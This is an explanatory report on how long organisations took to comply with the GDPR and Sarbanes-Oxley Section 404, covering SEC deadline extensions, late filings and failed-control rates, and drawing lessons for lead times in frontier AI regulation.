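# How long companies took to comply with the GDPR and Sarbanes-Oxley, and what that implies for frontier AI rules

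## What the two laws required and how delay is measured

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a United States law on the financial reporting of listed companies. Both required many organisations to set up internal procedures, document them and be ready by a fixed date to show that they worked. Regulators, auditors and academics left an unusually full record of how long this took. Governments are now setting similar deadlines for the companies that train the most advanced AI models, and the earlier record is some guide to how much time those companies need.

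### What the GDPR asked for

The EU already had a data protection directive from 1995. A directive sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own laws, and those national laws had come to differ. In the recitals of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), which give the reasons for the law, the legislators called the directive's aims sound but complained of fragmented application, legal uncertainty and a widespread public belief that people's data were at risk, especially online. A regulation applies directly in every member state, so the GDPR gave people the same rights and exposed organisations to equivalent penalties throughout the EU.

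The GDPR defines personal data as any information about an identifiable person, including online identifiers, so almost any organisation with customers or staff had work to do. It first had to find a lawful basis for each use of the data. The law allows six: the person's consent, a contract with that person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the organisation's legitimate interests where the person's rights do not outweigh them. The organisation also had to tell people which basis it was using. If it relied on consent, it had to be able to prove that people had given it, and to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it.

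The organisation also had to keep a written record of its processing, covering the purposes, the categories of people and data, the recipients, any transfers abroad and, where possible, the dates for deletion. Organisations with fewer than 250 employees are exempt unless the processing is more than occasional, is likely to put people's rights at risk or involves sensitive data such as health records. A small firm that runs a monthly payroll processes data more than occasionally, so on a plain reading few organisations qualify for the exemption.

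Two other duties have deadlines. When someone asks for a copy of their data, the organisation has one month to answer, free of charge, and can take two more if the request is complex. When data leak or go missing, it must notify the data protection authority, the national regulator that enforces the GDPR, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible. A breach unlikely to harm anyone is exempt. A late notice must give reasons for the delay. If the risk to people is high, the organisation must tell them too. Meeting either deadline takes more than a document drafted in advance, because somebody has to know where the data are and have the authority to act. That is probably the slow part of the work for an older company with dozens of separate databases.

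The GDPR caps fines for failures over records, security or breach notices at €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For failures over lawful basis, consent or people's rights, the cap is €20 million or 4%, again whichever is higher. The law also imposes a general duty of "accountability", which requires an organisation to comply and to be able to demonstrate that it does.

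The EU is now revising some of these duties. In November 2026 the European Parliament voted to raise the staff threshold for the records exemption to 1,000, with exceptions for high-risk processing, as Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD* (2026) reported. A month earlier the member states had agreed a negotiating position on other amendments. These would make "unfounded or excessive" requests easier to handle and reduce the number of cookie banners, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The evidence on compliance times concerns the duties as they stood in 2018.

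### What Sarbanes-Oxley asked for

Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* in July of that year, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and Tyco. Tyco's former chief executive and finance chief were later convicted of stealing hundreds of millions of dollars and falsifying business records, according to TechTarget. The Act's stated purpose is to protect investors "by improving the accuracy and reliability of corporate disclosures".

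Two sections of Sarbanes-Oxley matter here. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify personally, for each annual and quarterly report, that they have read it, that to their knowledge it contains no material untruth, and that they are responsible for the company's controls and have evaluated them. Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of listed companies, thirty days to put this requirement into effect.

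Section 404 took far longer. It covers internal control over financial reporting, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as rules on who may approve a payment, who reconciles the bank statement and who can alter the ledger software. Under Section 404(a), management must assess each year whether those controls are effective and publish its conclusion in the annual report. Under Section 404(b), the company's outside auditor must attest to that assessment. Accelerated filers, then defined as listed companies with at least $75 million of shares in public hands, first had to meet both requirements for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2004. That was more than two years after the Act, and the SEC had already postponed the date once.

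The SEC's *Staff Statement on Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2005) explains that controls need to give "reasonable assurance", the degree of assurance that would satisfy prudent officials in running their own affairs. The SEC had deliberately not specified how much testing or documentation was enough, but it did require companies to report their controls as ineffective if they found a material weakness and had not repaired it by year-end. A material weakness is a flaw serious enough that a significant misstatement could go undetected.

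Both laws built on existing duties. American listed companies had been required to maintain accounting controls since the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, and Section 404 added an annual assessment of those controls, an auditor's attestation and public reporting. European organisations had been subject to the 1995 Data Protection Directive for two decades. Companies therefore spent the compliance period upgrading and documenting procedures that the law already expected them to have in some form, and that many evidently lacked.

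### The dates in a law's life

There are several correct dates for when the GDPR came in. The dates below come mostly from EU Monitor's *General Data Protection Regulation*, a dossier on the law's passage.

| Date | Event | Position of an organisation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | The European Commission proposes the law | Nothing binds, and the text may still change |
| 27 April 2016 | Adoption: Parliament and Council sign the final text | The duties are known |
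| 24 May 2016 | Entry into force, twenty days after publication | The law exists, but the 1995 directive still governs |
| 25 May 2018 | Application | The duties bind, fines become possible and the directive lapses |
| After 25 May 2018 | First penalties | Depends on the national authority |

Lead time is the interval between a rule's final adoption and its application date, the day from which organisations must obey it. For the GDPR it was two years and four weeks. The usual figure of two years counts from entry into force, but counting from adoption better shows how long organisations had to prepare, since the text was final from that day. Many had warning of the law from 2012, while its text was still being negotiated.

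The last row of the table has no fixed date because legislators do not set one. Authorities could issue fines from the first day, but they first had to receive complaints, investigate and hear the other side. By the end of November 2019, eighteen months after the GDPR began to apply, 22 authorities had issued about 785 fines in total, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020).

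A phase-in makes duties binding in steps, by type of duty, size of company or age of product. Section 404 had one, with accelerated filers complying first. The GDPR had none, so every duty applied to every organisation on the same day. Under recital 171 (GDPR.eu, *Recital 171 Repeal of Directive 95/46/EC and transitional provisions*), organisations had the same two years to bring existing processing into line, though they could keep relying on old consents that met the new standard.

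A grace period is a time after the application date in which the authorities do not penalise breaches, or penalise them less. Writers often use the phrase for lead time as well. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2018) refers to the GDPR's "two-year grace period", though the GDPR's text contains no grace period. In one place it also gives 24 May 2016, the day the GDPR entered into force, as the date of adoption. Confusing the two periods does no harm in a study of websites, but it matters in the design of a law, because an organisation that has done nothing during a lead time has broken no rule, while one that has done nothing during a grace period is already in breach and may owe compensation to the people it has harmed.

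### Postponement, lateness and paper compliance

People who say that compliance with a law "took years" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often useless for the others.

Postponement occurs when the legislator or regulator moves the application date, as the SEC did repeatedly for smaller companies under Section 404. Statutes, SEC releases and the EU's Official Journal record every postponement, with the exact old and new dates and usually a reason. These documents are weak evidence of whether companies could have met the original date, because the officials who granted more time relied mostly on what companies told them. A company that is unready on the original date is also not late if the date has moved, so a law whose deadlines are repeatedly postponed can show very few missed deadlines.

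An organisation is late when it misses a deadline that has not been moved. The implementation lag is the time between the date a rule starts to apply and the date the organisation does what the rule requires. Outsiders can measure much of this for Section 404 because companies publish the assessment in an annual report with a due date. They can count the companies that filed late and those that reported ineffective controls, but the two counts measure different things. A company that files on time and reports a material weakness has met its Section 404 duty to report, but its report shows that it still had not done what the 1977 law required.

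Unlike Section 404, the GDPR doesn't require organisations to file a declaration of compliance, and authorities see processing records only if they ask for them. Section 404 also gives companies a protected way to admit failure, whereas under the GDPR an admission is evidence of a breach. The evidence on delay therefore comes from surveys, in which organisations assess themselves, and from authorities' decisions. Surveys can cover thousands of firms, but respondents may not be candid or may misunderstand the law. Decisions rest on investigation and are far more reliable about the individual case, but authorities find cases through complaints and breach notices rather than by sampling, so the 785 fines are almost no help in estimating what share of organisations was late.

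Paper compliance, in which an organisation has the right documents by the deadline but carries on as before, is the hardest to detect. Surveys normally miss it because respondents can truthfully say that the policy exists, and so do counts of filings. Detecting it requires observing the practice itself, separately from the document that describes it.

This is possible for websites because anyone can load a page and see what it does. Degeling and colleagues scanned the 500 most visited sites in each of the 28 EU member states, monthly through most of 2018, and recorded their privacy policies and the tracking software they ran. Half of the sites updated their policies in May 2018, the month of the deadline, but the amount of tracking stayed the same. This is good evidence that sites changed their documents but not their practices, at least as far as an outside scan can detect. It does not prove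 that the tracking was unlawful, because that depends on the legal basis each site could claim, and a scan cannot detect what a company does with data on its own servers.

Financial controls are harder to observe from outside. The SEC's staff wrote in 2005 that in many companies the first year's assessment had become "a mechanistic, check-the-box exercise". They mostly objected that companies and auditors had documented and tested too many controls without asking which ones mattered, and they also reported that companies had made real improvements. The remark is therefore better evidence of misdirected effort than of sham compliance. Outsiders could look for companies that declared their controls effective and later had to correct their accounts. This check is imperfect because reasonable controls let some errors through, and the same staff noted that a correction does not always imply a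 material weakness.

### Why lead time is in dispute for frontier AI

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face duties that resemble those in the GDPR and Sarbanes-Oxley. Rules adopted or proposed in the EU and the United States include, in varying combinations, duties to publish a frontier AI framework (a document on how the developer assesses and limits severe risks), report serious incidents, document models, secure them against theft and submit to outside audits. Supporters of short lead times argue that developers replace their models within months, so a wait as long as the GDPR's would allow several generations to be released before any duty applied. They add that these developers are few and rich, and that several published such frameworks before any law required them. Supporters of longer lead times argue that much of the work depends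 on other people, because the standards that would define an adequate risk assessment are unfinished and few auditors are able to judge one. They expect a company pressed for time to produce the documents first and the safeguards later, if at all. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the European Commission's package of November 2025, which proposed amending both the GDPR and the EU's AI Act to cut compliance costs.

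## How the Section 404 deadlines moved, 2002 to 2010

Congress told the SEC to write the rules for Section 404 but set no date. The SEC published a proposal in October 2002 and a final rule in June 2003. It then announced six extensions before Congress exempted smaller companies from the auditor's part of the requirement in 2010.

In the table below, larger companies are the accelerated filers and smaller companies are the rest, which made up about 44% of the domestic companies that filed periodic reports with the SEC at the end of 2005. The duty began with a company's first financial year ending on or after the date shown. Most of the dates come from two releases in which the SEC recounted its earlier decisions, a 2006 Federal Register notice and *Internal Control Over Financial Reporting in Exchange Act Periodic Reports* (2009).

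| Decision | Companies and duty | Old date | New date | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2003 | Larger, both duties | 15 September 2003 (proposed) | 15 June 2004 | Companies and auditors need time to prepare |
| June 2003 | Smaller, both duties | 15 September 2003 (proposed) | 15 April 2005 | Smaller companies may find the report harder to prepare |
| February 2004 | Larger, both duties | 15 June 2004 | 15 November 2004 | The new auditing standard is not final |
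| February 2004 | Smaller, both duties | 15 April 2005 | 15 July 2005 | The new auditing standard is not final |
| March 2005 | Smaller, both duties | 15 July 2005 | 15 July 2006 | Guidance for small companies is on its way |
| September 2005 | Smaller, both duties | 15 July 2006 | 15 July 2007 | That guidance is still unfinished |
| December 2006 | Smaller, management's report | 15 July 2007 | 15 December 2007 | The SEC is preparing its own guidance for management |
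| December 2006 | Smaller, auditor's attestation | 15 July 2007 | 15 December 2008 | The auditing standard is under revision, and a later start spreads the cost |
| June 2008 | Smaller, auditor's attestation | 15 December 2008 | 15 December 2009 | The SEC wants to study costs, and guidance for small companies' auditors is not final |
| October 2009 | Smaller, auditor's attestation | 15 December 2009 | 15 June 2010 | The study came out close to the deadline, and many companies may not have prepared |
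| July 2010 | Smaller, auditor's attestation | 15 June 2010 | Abolished | Congress exempts smaller companies in the Dodd-Frank Act |

Mondaq's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act Section 404(b)* also counts six delays for smaller companies up to October 2009. The number of delays is a poor guide to how much time companies gained, because an extension could leave the deadline unchanged for the many companies whose financial year ends on 31 December. The June 2003 rule required larger companies with a December year-end to assess their controls as of 31 December 2004, and the February 2004 extension did not change that date, as Perkins Coie's *SEC Extends Dates for Implementation of Sarbanes-Oxley* pointed out. The extension gave companies with June or September year-ends an extra year.

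The SEC described the last extension for smaller companies as six months, but it gave a company with a December year-end a full year, from 31 December 2009 to 31 December 2010. Over the whole period, such a company gained two years for management's report, from the end of 2005 to the end of 2007. It gained five years for the attestation, which was then no longer required.

### How much time companies had

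The lead time for Section 404 can be counted from either of two adoption dates. When the Act became law on 30 July 2002, companies knew that they would need an assessment and an attestation. They did not learn what the assessment had to contain until the SEC's final rule of 5 June 2003. The last column below counts from a third date, when the SEC approved the detailed standard or guidance that the work depended on.

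| Duty | Application date | From the Act | From the final rule | From the detailed standard or guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger companies, both duties | 15 November 2004 | 27 months | 17 months | 5 months (first auditing standard) |
| Smaller companies, management's report | 15 December 2007 | 64 months | 54 months | 6 months (guidance for management) |
| Smaller companies, attestation (last date set) | 15 June 2010 | 94 months | 84 months | 35 months (revised auditing standard) |

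Larger companies had 17 months from the final rule to comply, compared with 25 for the GDPR. Smaller companies had three times as long as larger ones to produce a management report, but each group's detailed text was only about half a year old when its requirement took effect. The last column somewhat understates the time available, since drafts of both texts had circulated for months, and companies with summer year-ends in 2004 had already built their work around the draft auditing standard. Even so, smaller companies spent most of their extra years waiting for instructions.

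The SEC's October 2002 proposal would have given companies far less time to comply than the final rule did. The final rule, *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting and Certification of Disclosure* (2003), appeared only three months before the compliance date first proposed. Accounting firms and lawyers had asked for more time, and the SEC agreed, partly because of the amount of work involved and the limited supply of outside professionals companies could hire.

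### What arrived late

The auditors' instructions were the first bottleneck. Sarbanes-Oxley had created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set standards for the auditors of listed companies, and Section 404(b) required auditors to follow its standard when they attested to a company's assessment. In April 2003 the PCAOB adopted the profession's existing attestation standard as a stopgap, so auditors had something to work from, but everyone expected a replacement. The PCAOB proposed one in October 2003, received nearly 200 comment letters, and had not finished it by February 2004, when larger companies with June year-ends were more than halfway through the first year they would have to report on.

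The SEC approved the new standard, Auditing Standard No. 2 (AS 2), on 17 June 2004. Under the June 2003 rule, the first larger companies would have had to assess their controls as of 15 June. Without the February extension, their auditors would have had to choose between an obsolete standard and one that did not yet apply.

Managers waited much longer than auditors for detailed instructions on assessing controls. The US Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, reported in April 2006 that companies had therefore largely modelled their assessments on AS 2, the standard that told auditors how to examine controls, as the SEC acknowledged in its Federal Register notice. The SEC issued guidance for management on 20 June 2007, by which time larger companies with December year-ends had completed three annual rounds. On 25 July 2007 it approved Auditing Standard No. 5 (AS 5), which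 replaced AS 2 and told auditors to concentrate on the riskiest areas and to fit the audit to the company's size and complexity.

Smaller companies were also waiting for a private body, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations (COSO). The SEC requires management to judge its controls against a recognised framework, and COSO's was the usual example. At the request of the SEC's staff, COSO set up a task force to adapt the framework for small companies. The SEC's March 2005 release, *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting and Certification of Disclosure*, granted a further year and gave that summer as the expected date for the result, which came on 11 July 2006. The SEC also planned to publish the first findings of its own cost study in the autumn of 2008, but published the study on 2 October 2009. Both were about a year late, and the SEC postponed a deadline each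 time.

Companies needed the same staff for other reforms. Larger companies were due to start filing their annual reports within 60 days of year-end instead of 75. In the week that Section 404 began to apply, the SEC (2004) postponed that change for a year so that companies and auditors could concentrate on internal controls. The SEC (2005) then limited the 60-day deadline to companies with at least $700 million of shares in public hands. In March 2005, the SEC gave foreign companies extra time to comply with Section 404, partly because some 7,000 companies in the EU were changing to new international accounting standards at the time.

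The SEC (2004) made one more concession to some larger companies on 30 November 2004, two weeks after the duty began to apply. Those with less than $700 million of shares in public hands could file their first internal control reports up to 45 days after the rest of the annual report. The SEC's chief accountant cited resource constraints at accounting firms and smaller public companies. Companies still had to assess their controls as of the same year-end.

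### Section 302 took effect in thirty days

The SEC adopted the certification rules on 28 August 2002, and they took effect the next day, thirty days after the Act became law. Section 906, a separate criminal provision, required another certificate and applied immediately on enactment.

Signing a certificate required no auditor, new standard or outside framework, and the chief executive and finance chief already had access to everything they needed. Haste still led to inconsistent filing. Because Section 906 came without filing instructions, some companies sent the certificate to the SEC as a private letter, some put it in the text of the report and others attached it as an exhibit. The SEC prescribed a uniform exhibit nearly a year later.

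Part of the Section 302 certification was also delayed. In June 2003 the SEC added wording in which the officers accept responsibility for designing and maintaining internal control over financial reporting, but it let them omit that wording until their company's first Section 404 report. For a smaller company with a December year-end, that meant early 2008. Section 302 therefore shows that a personal declaration can bind within weeks, but the part that depended on new internal work had to wait for that work.

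### Reports that companies "furnished" and did not "file"

In December 2006, the SEC separated management's report from the auditor's attestation, which created a problem for honest managers. A company might declare its controls effective in the first year and have its auditor contradict it in the second. Investors could then treat the first declaration as a false statement to the regulator.

The SEC responded by treating the first report as "furnished" and not "filed", which changed the liability rules that applied. Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets investors sue over a false or misleading statement of material fact in a filed document if they traded in reliance on it at a price it affected. The defendant can avoid liability by proving that it acted in good faith and did not know the statement was false. Section 18 does not cover a furnished report unless the company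 chooses to have it apply. The report remains subject to Rule 10b-5, the general rule against securities fraud, as the SEC noted in *Internal Control Over Financial Reporting in Exchange Act Periodic Reports* (2008). Under that rule, the investor has to prove that the defendant intended to deceive or was at least reckless. The change therefore mainly protected managers who had made honest mistakes.

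As with other laws, this can be called a partial grace period, because the duty applied in full but one route to a penalty was closed for a time. Companies also had to state in the report that no auditor had attested to it. Some accounting firms objected that managers would be more likely to overlook material weaknesses if no auditor checked their work. The SEC conceded that investors would get less assurance, but argued that they would get management's report sooner than if both the report and the attestation were delayed again.

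The SEC designed the protection to last one year, but renewed it in 2008 and again in 2009 as the attestation date slipped. A company with a December year-end could therefore furnish three annual reports in a row. In 2008 the accounting firm Ernst & Young and CalPERS, the California public pension fund, argued that companies no longer needed the protection for a second year. Three other commenters wanted to keep it until an auditor had examined the controls, and the SEC agreed with them.

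The December 2006 release also contained a phase-in with no end date. A newly listed company could omit both reports from its first annual report but had to include them from the second, subject to the other extensions. The SEC has never had to extend this phase-in, because each company's deadline depends on when it listed, not on a fixed date.

### Why the dates moved

Although the SEC extended the Section 404 deadlines six times, there is little evidence that larger companies could not do the work. The SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting and Certification of Disclosure* (2004) records that Microsoft, Procter & Gamble, Cardinal Health, Costco and WD-40 wrote to the SEC and the PCAOB in January 2004 to ask for more time. They argued that auditors could not properly apply an unfinished standard to a financial year that was nearly over. That objection was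 about the standard and its timing, so it is little evidence of whether Microsoft could assess its controls. After the first round of reports, the SEC kept the date for larger companies and offered them guidance. Its *Commission Statement on Implementation of Internal Control Reporting Requirements* (2005) attributed almost all the significant complaints to "a mechanical, and even overly cautious" application of the rules. Some of these companies did file late or report failed controls, but by then their deadline was no longer changing.

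It is impossible to tell from the extensions whether smaller companies could have met their original dates, because the extensions changed how much they prepared. In March 2005 the SEC warned them not to slow down. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, told the SEC in 2006 that, according to anecdotal evidence, smaller companies had not used the earlier extensions to prepare. By October 2009 officials feared that a significant number had done nothing while waiting for the cost study. The SEC had given them reason to wait by promising, in its December 2006 release, to consider moving both dates again if the pending guidance or the revised auditing standard made that necessary. By then a finance chief had seen four extensions and would be paying an auditor for work under a standard about to change, so it would have been sensible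 to hold off. If a regulator has led companies to expect another extension, their unreadiness at a deadline is weak evidence that they could not have met it.

Unfinished rules explain more of the delays, but not all of them. The SEC issued its guidance for management's report in June 2007, kept the date of 15 December 2007, and smaller companies began to report. But it moved the attestation date for smaller companies in 2008 and again in 2009, even though AS 5 had been in force since 2007 and auditors of larger companies were already using it.

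The reasons for the last two postponements were also different. The SEC granted the 2008 extension partly because auditors of small companies lacked guidance, which the PCAOB published in final form in January 2009, and partly because of a study of whether the reforms had made compliance cheaper. The study was meant to help officials decide whether the requirement was worth imposing, and companies did not need it to comply. In October 2009 the SEC postponed the attestation again, while declaring in the same release that all the steps necessary to implement Section 404 were complete. It added that an auditor's attestation was an important safeguard, and that without one some companies might wrongly conclude that their controls worked.

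The remaining explanation is political pressure, which the SEC's releases partly document. In 2006, 35 of the 36 commenters supported a further extension, most of them companies, trade associations and accounting firms. The one exception, the Council of Institutional Investors, would still have accepted one more modest delay. In 2008 the 67 letters split about evenly, but 49 of them came from students at the University of Wisconsin-La Crosse, so the tally is a very poor measure of opinion. It is more telling that the SEC cited a letter from the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate's small business committee, and a hearing of the House small business committee, as examples of the concerns behind the 2008 extension.

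In October 2009, SEC chair Mary Schapiro announced that there would be "no further Commission extensions", according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Small Public Companies Have Six More Months to Meet SOX Internal Controls* (2009). Pressure from Congress continued, and within a week a member of the House had introduced a bill to exempt small businesses from the attestation. Posner noted the bill in *SEC extends SOX 404(b) compliance date—again—for non-accelerated filers* and guessed that the SEC would keep to its deadline this time unless Congress stepped in.

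Congress exempted every company that is not an accelerated filer from Section 404(b) through Section 989G of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010. The last compliance date the SEC had set had passed five weeks earlier, but smaller companies had 90 days after year-end to file, so even those with financial years ending that June had not yet reached their filing deadline. Smaller companies as a group therefore never had to provide the auditor's attestation, after nearly eight years of preparation for it.

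Lobbying is the best explanation of that outcome, though small companies had a real grievance, since they paid more in proportion to their size. The releases do not show how much each mattered, because they include only the reasons officials were willing to publish. They do show that the eight years before Congress dropped the attestation requirement do not measure how long small companies needed to prepare, because most probably never tried.

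### The 2026 proposal

Dodd-Frank tied the exemption to the SEC's own categories of company, so the SEC can widen it by redefining them. In May 2026 the SEC proposed replacing its overlapping categories with two main ones and requiring an auditor's attestation only from companies in the top one, according to Cooley's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Rules and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026). A company would enter the top category only if it had at least $2 billion of shares in public hands, up from $700 million, and had been a reporting company for at least 60 months, up from 12 (Gibson Dunn, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*). The SEC estimates that 80.8% of public companies would then be non-accelerated filers, compared with 64.6% under the existing rules, as Mondaq reported. Some companies that have paid for attestations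 since 2004 could stop, and a company that listed its shares after the change would have at least five years before its first one.

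## Late reports and failed controls under Section 404

Once Section 404 applied, outsiders could see from each annual report when a company had filed and whether its managers judged its controls effective. These records begin in late 2004 for larger companies and about three years later for smaller ones. Filing late and having weak controls are different failures, but the same companies often had both.

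### Late annual reports

Impink, Lubberink and colleagues (2011), in *Did accelerated filing requirements and SOX Section 404 affect the timeliness*, compared the filing dates of 38,414 annual reports with their deadlines. The reports covered the financial years 1999 to 2006 and came from companies on the New York, American and NASDAQ exchanges. Smaller companies had 90 days after year-end to file. The deadline became 75 days for larger companies in December 2003 and 60 days for the largest in December 2006. In all, 3,419 reports (9%) were late. Late filers tended to be small, with a median market value of about $50 million, against about $280 million for companies that filed on time.

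The table gives the number of late reports, with the share of each group's reports in brackets.

| Financial year | All companies | Larger companies | Larger, effective controls | Larger, material weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 321 (7%) | 101 (4%) | Not yet reported | Not yet reported |
| 2004 | 634 (14%) | 440 (13%) | 178 (6%) | 262 (52%) |
| 2005 | 484 (11%) | 326 (9%) | 115 (4%) | 211 (52%) |
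| 2006 | 295 (7%) | 233 (7%) | 106 (4%) | 127 (48%) |

Late filing doubled in the first year of Section 404 and was back at its old level by the third. Larger companies account for all of the increase. Late reports from the remaining companies, most of which did not yet have to comply with Section 404, fell from 220 in 2003 to 194 in 2004. Larger companies with a material weakness filed late in 600 of 1,178 cases.

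Companies with weak controls are often small, indebted or loss-making, and such companies are more likely to file late anyway. Impink and colleagues therefore ran a regression that held constant size, debt, losses, share returns, mergers, changes of auditor and other factors. It covered 34,191 reports from companies that had been on time the year before, so habitual latecomers cannot explain the results. In one version, having to comply with Section 404 multiplied the odds of filing late by about two and a half in 2004. When they also accounted for whether a company had reported a material weakness, the effect disappeared for companies with effective controls, and a weakness multiplied the odds by between 16 and 26, depending on the year.

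Accounting errors explain part of the link between late reports and failed controls. A company that finds a large error while closing its books may miss the deadline because of it, and its auditor may treat the same error as proof of a control weakness. Impink and colleagues therefore treat late filing as itself a sign of poor controls. Their result is fair evidence that a larger company with sound books could meet the first deadline, but much weaker evidence that the others were late because the assessment took too long. Some companies did give that reason. Graphic Packaging told the SEC that its 2004 accounts were late because the new audit procedures had taken longer than expected in their first year.

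A company that cannot file on time can notify the SEC, give a reason and automatically receive 15 more days. Impink and colleagues still count such a company as late, and 94% of their late filers had given notice. Across all eight years, 23% of those that gave notice also missed the extended date. That share may have been higher in 2004, but many of the 440 larger companies that were late that year were probably only days late.

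The measure is also too lenient because it counts larger companies that used the SEC's 45-day extension for their first control report as punctual, and it leaves out companies that avoided the requirement altogether. Impink and colleagues cite studies finding that small firms tried to stay below the size threshold, and others finding that more companies went private or deregistered after the Act.

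### Failed controls at larger companies

Scarborough and Taylor, an SEC accountant and an accounting professor, found that 598 of the 3,801 companies that filed a management report in the first year (15.7%) disclosed at least one material weakness. In the second year, 402 of 3,907 did (10.3%). A later count by the consultancy Lord & Benoit, reported in the magazine CFO, put the share at about 17% in the first year, 10% in the second and 8.6% in the third.

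Only 154 companies failed in both of the first two years, so about three-quarters of those that failed in the first year had either repaired their controls by the second or dropped out of the count. Another 248 companies failed in the second year but not the first, and some of them were presumably new to the requirement. Most larger companies that failed at the start probably had an implementation lag of about a year.

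Almost all of the 598 companies that failed had misapplied accounting rules, most often on tax and revenue, and 93% had faults in their documentation, policies or procedures. About half lacked enough trained accounting staff, and about half had needed large or numerous corrections to their draft accounts at year-end. Companies worth less than $700 million made up 64% of the failures, more than their share of all filers, but 30 of the 598 were worth over $5 billion.

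Managers had missed most of these problems, or had kept quiet about them. An earlier report by Lord & Benoit found that only one in 12 companies with ineffective controls under Section 404 had reported ineffective controls in its Section 302 certificates a year before. One in eight had done so in the previous quarter, and nine in ten did so in the same period as the failed assessment. Section 302 evaluations cover disclosure controls, which overlap with financial controls but are not identical to them, so some gap is natural. But a jump from one in eight to nine in ten within a quarter is too large for that to explain. Companies evidently disclosed few of these problems in their certificates until managers had to test the controls and an auditor checked the result.

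Scarborough and Taylor also cite figures showing that restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, fell 14% between 2005 and 2006 among companies subject to Section 404 and rose 40% among the rest. They credit the difference to better controls, which is plausible but hard to separate from timing. In the first round, 44% of the companies with ineffective controls had disclosed a restatement or withdrawn reliance on earlier filings. Because these larger companies had already corrected old errors, they would probably have had fewer to correct a year later in any case.

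### Smaller companies' first reports

Lord & Benoit reviewed 3,321 smaller companies in their first year under the duty, with fiscal years ending from December 2007 through January 2008. According to CFO, 65% declared their controls effective and "more than one-third" declared them ineffective, about double the rate among larger companies in their first year.

That comparison is probably wrong. CFO also says that 575 companies (17% of 3,321) reported ineffective controls and that nearly 20% did not comply with the duty at all. Together with the 65%, these shares add up to about 100%, so the "more than one-third" most likely includes companies that gave no valid opinion. Among companies that did give one, the failure rate would be about 21%, somewhat above the 16% or 17% for larger companies in their first year.

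The true failure rate may be higher than 21%, because no auditor had checked these reports, and Lord & Benoit suspected that fewer companies would have passed if one had. The Section 302 certificates make that suspicion more plausible. Of the 575 companies, 78% cited problems with staff competence or senior management's attitude, and 33% relied too heavily on their outside auditors, who are supposed to be independent of the accounts they check.

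Lord & Benoit concluded that the extra years had done little to improve controls or to prepare companies for the assessment. Its count alone cannot establish this, because nobody knows how the same companies would have done in 2004. Treasury & Risk's *Small Companies on SOX* (2008) reported its finding that about a third of the companies had left the work until the last minute. Peter Nelson, a partner in a Houston audit firm for small companies, told the magazine that one client in 40 was prepared. This fits the earlier evidence that small companies had waited for another extension.

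### Reports that never came

Some smaller companies left out the management report. In early March 2008, a lawyer tracking the filings found that about half of the short-form annual reports he had seen omitted it without explanation, according to Lynn's *Déjà vu All Over Again* (2008). That share is far too high for smaller companies as a whole, because he was looking at early filers on a form reserved for small businesses, and most of those using the standard form seemed to have included the report. Lord & Benoit's figures, as given by Treasury & Risk, are the better guide. They show that 7% filed no report on their controls and another 12% filed a faulty one, roughly 630 companies in total.

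SEC staff reviewed a selection of first-time filers to find out why. The Center for Audit Quality's *SEC's Findings of Section 404(a) Deficiencies for First Time Filers* (2008), a bulletin for audit firms, lists the reasons. Some companies had begun the assessment and run out of time or money. Others had confused it with the separate evaluation of disclosure controls, or wrongly believed that they counted as newly listed. Some thought that the SEC had postponed management's report along with the auditor's attestation, an understandable mistake after five extensions. Others did the assessment but left out the conclusion. But Robert Benoit, the consultancy's president, told Treasury & Risk that the companies "just decided they weren't going to do it". The staff published no numbers for each reason, so it is unclear how many companies were confused and how many chose not to comply.

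When larger companies omitted a report in their first year, the SEC staff had mostly worked with them to correct the problem, and Lynn thought the staff might do so again. But under an interpretation the staff had published by July 2008, an annual report without management's assessment was "materially deficient", and the company was neither current nor timely in its filings. The company could not use the short registration form that lets established companies sell new shares quickly, and it had to suspend share sales under some existing registrations, including those for employees. Its shareholders could no longer use Rule 144, which allows them to resell certain restricted shares. Filing the missing report later restored most of these rights, but the company still counted as untimely and could not file a new short form. The staff's position was the same in the SEC's *Financial Reporting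 Manual* (2017).

Section 404 required management to report on the company's controls, whether or not it found them effective. So the share of larger companies with ineffective controls, 15.7%, does not show how many missed the deadline. About half of those companies also filed late, so adding the 15.7% to the 13% that filed late would count them twice. For smaller companies, the closest figure for the share that missed the deadline is the 19% with no report or a faulty one, though it leaves out companies that filed a valid report late.

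The rates are better evidence of how many companies still lacked sound controls, though still imperfect, because a company can report a clean result if its managers are careless and no auditor checks its controls. A higher failure rate may therefore mean worse controls or a more honest search for faults.

### Weaknesses that lasted

Many small companies still reported ineffective controls years after Section 404 took effect. *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2021), from the research firm Audit Analytics, covers seventeen years of reports. For financial year 2020, management declared controls ineffective in 38.6% of the reports filed without an auditor's attestation, a total of 1,183 companies. Auditors found controls ineffective in only 4.6% of their attestations.

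The management-only figure had been 42.7% a year earlier, but part of the fall came from a change in which companies the group included. In April 2020 the SEC exempted some low-revenue companies from the auditor attestation. These companies moved into the management-only group with controls that an auditor had already examined, which lowered the group's failure rate without any company fixing its controls.

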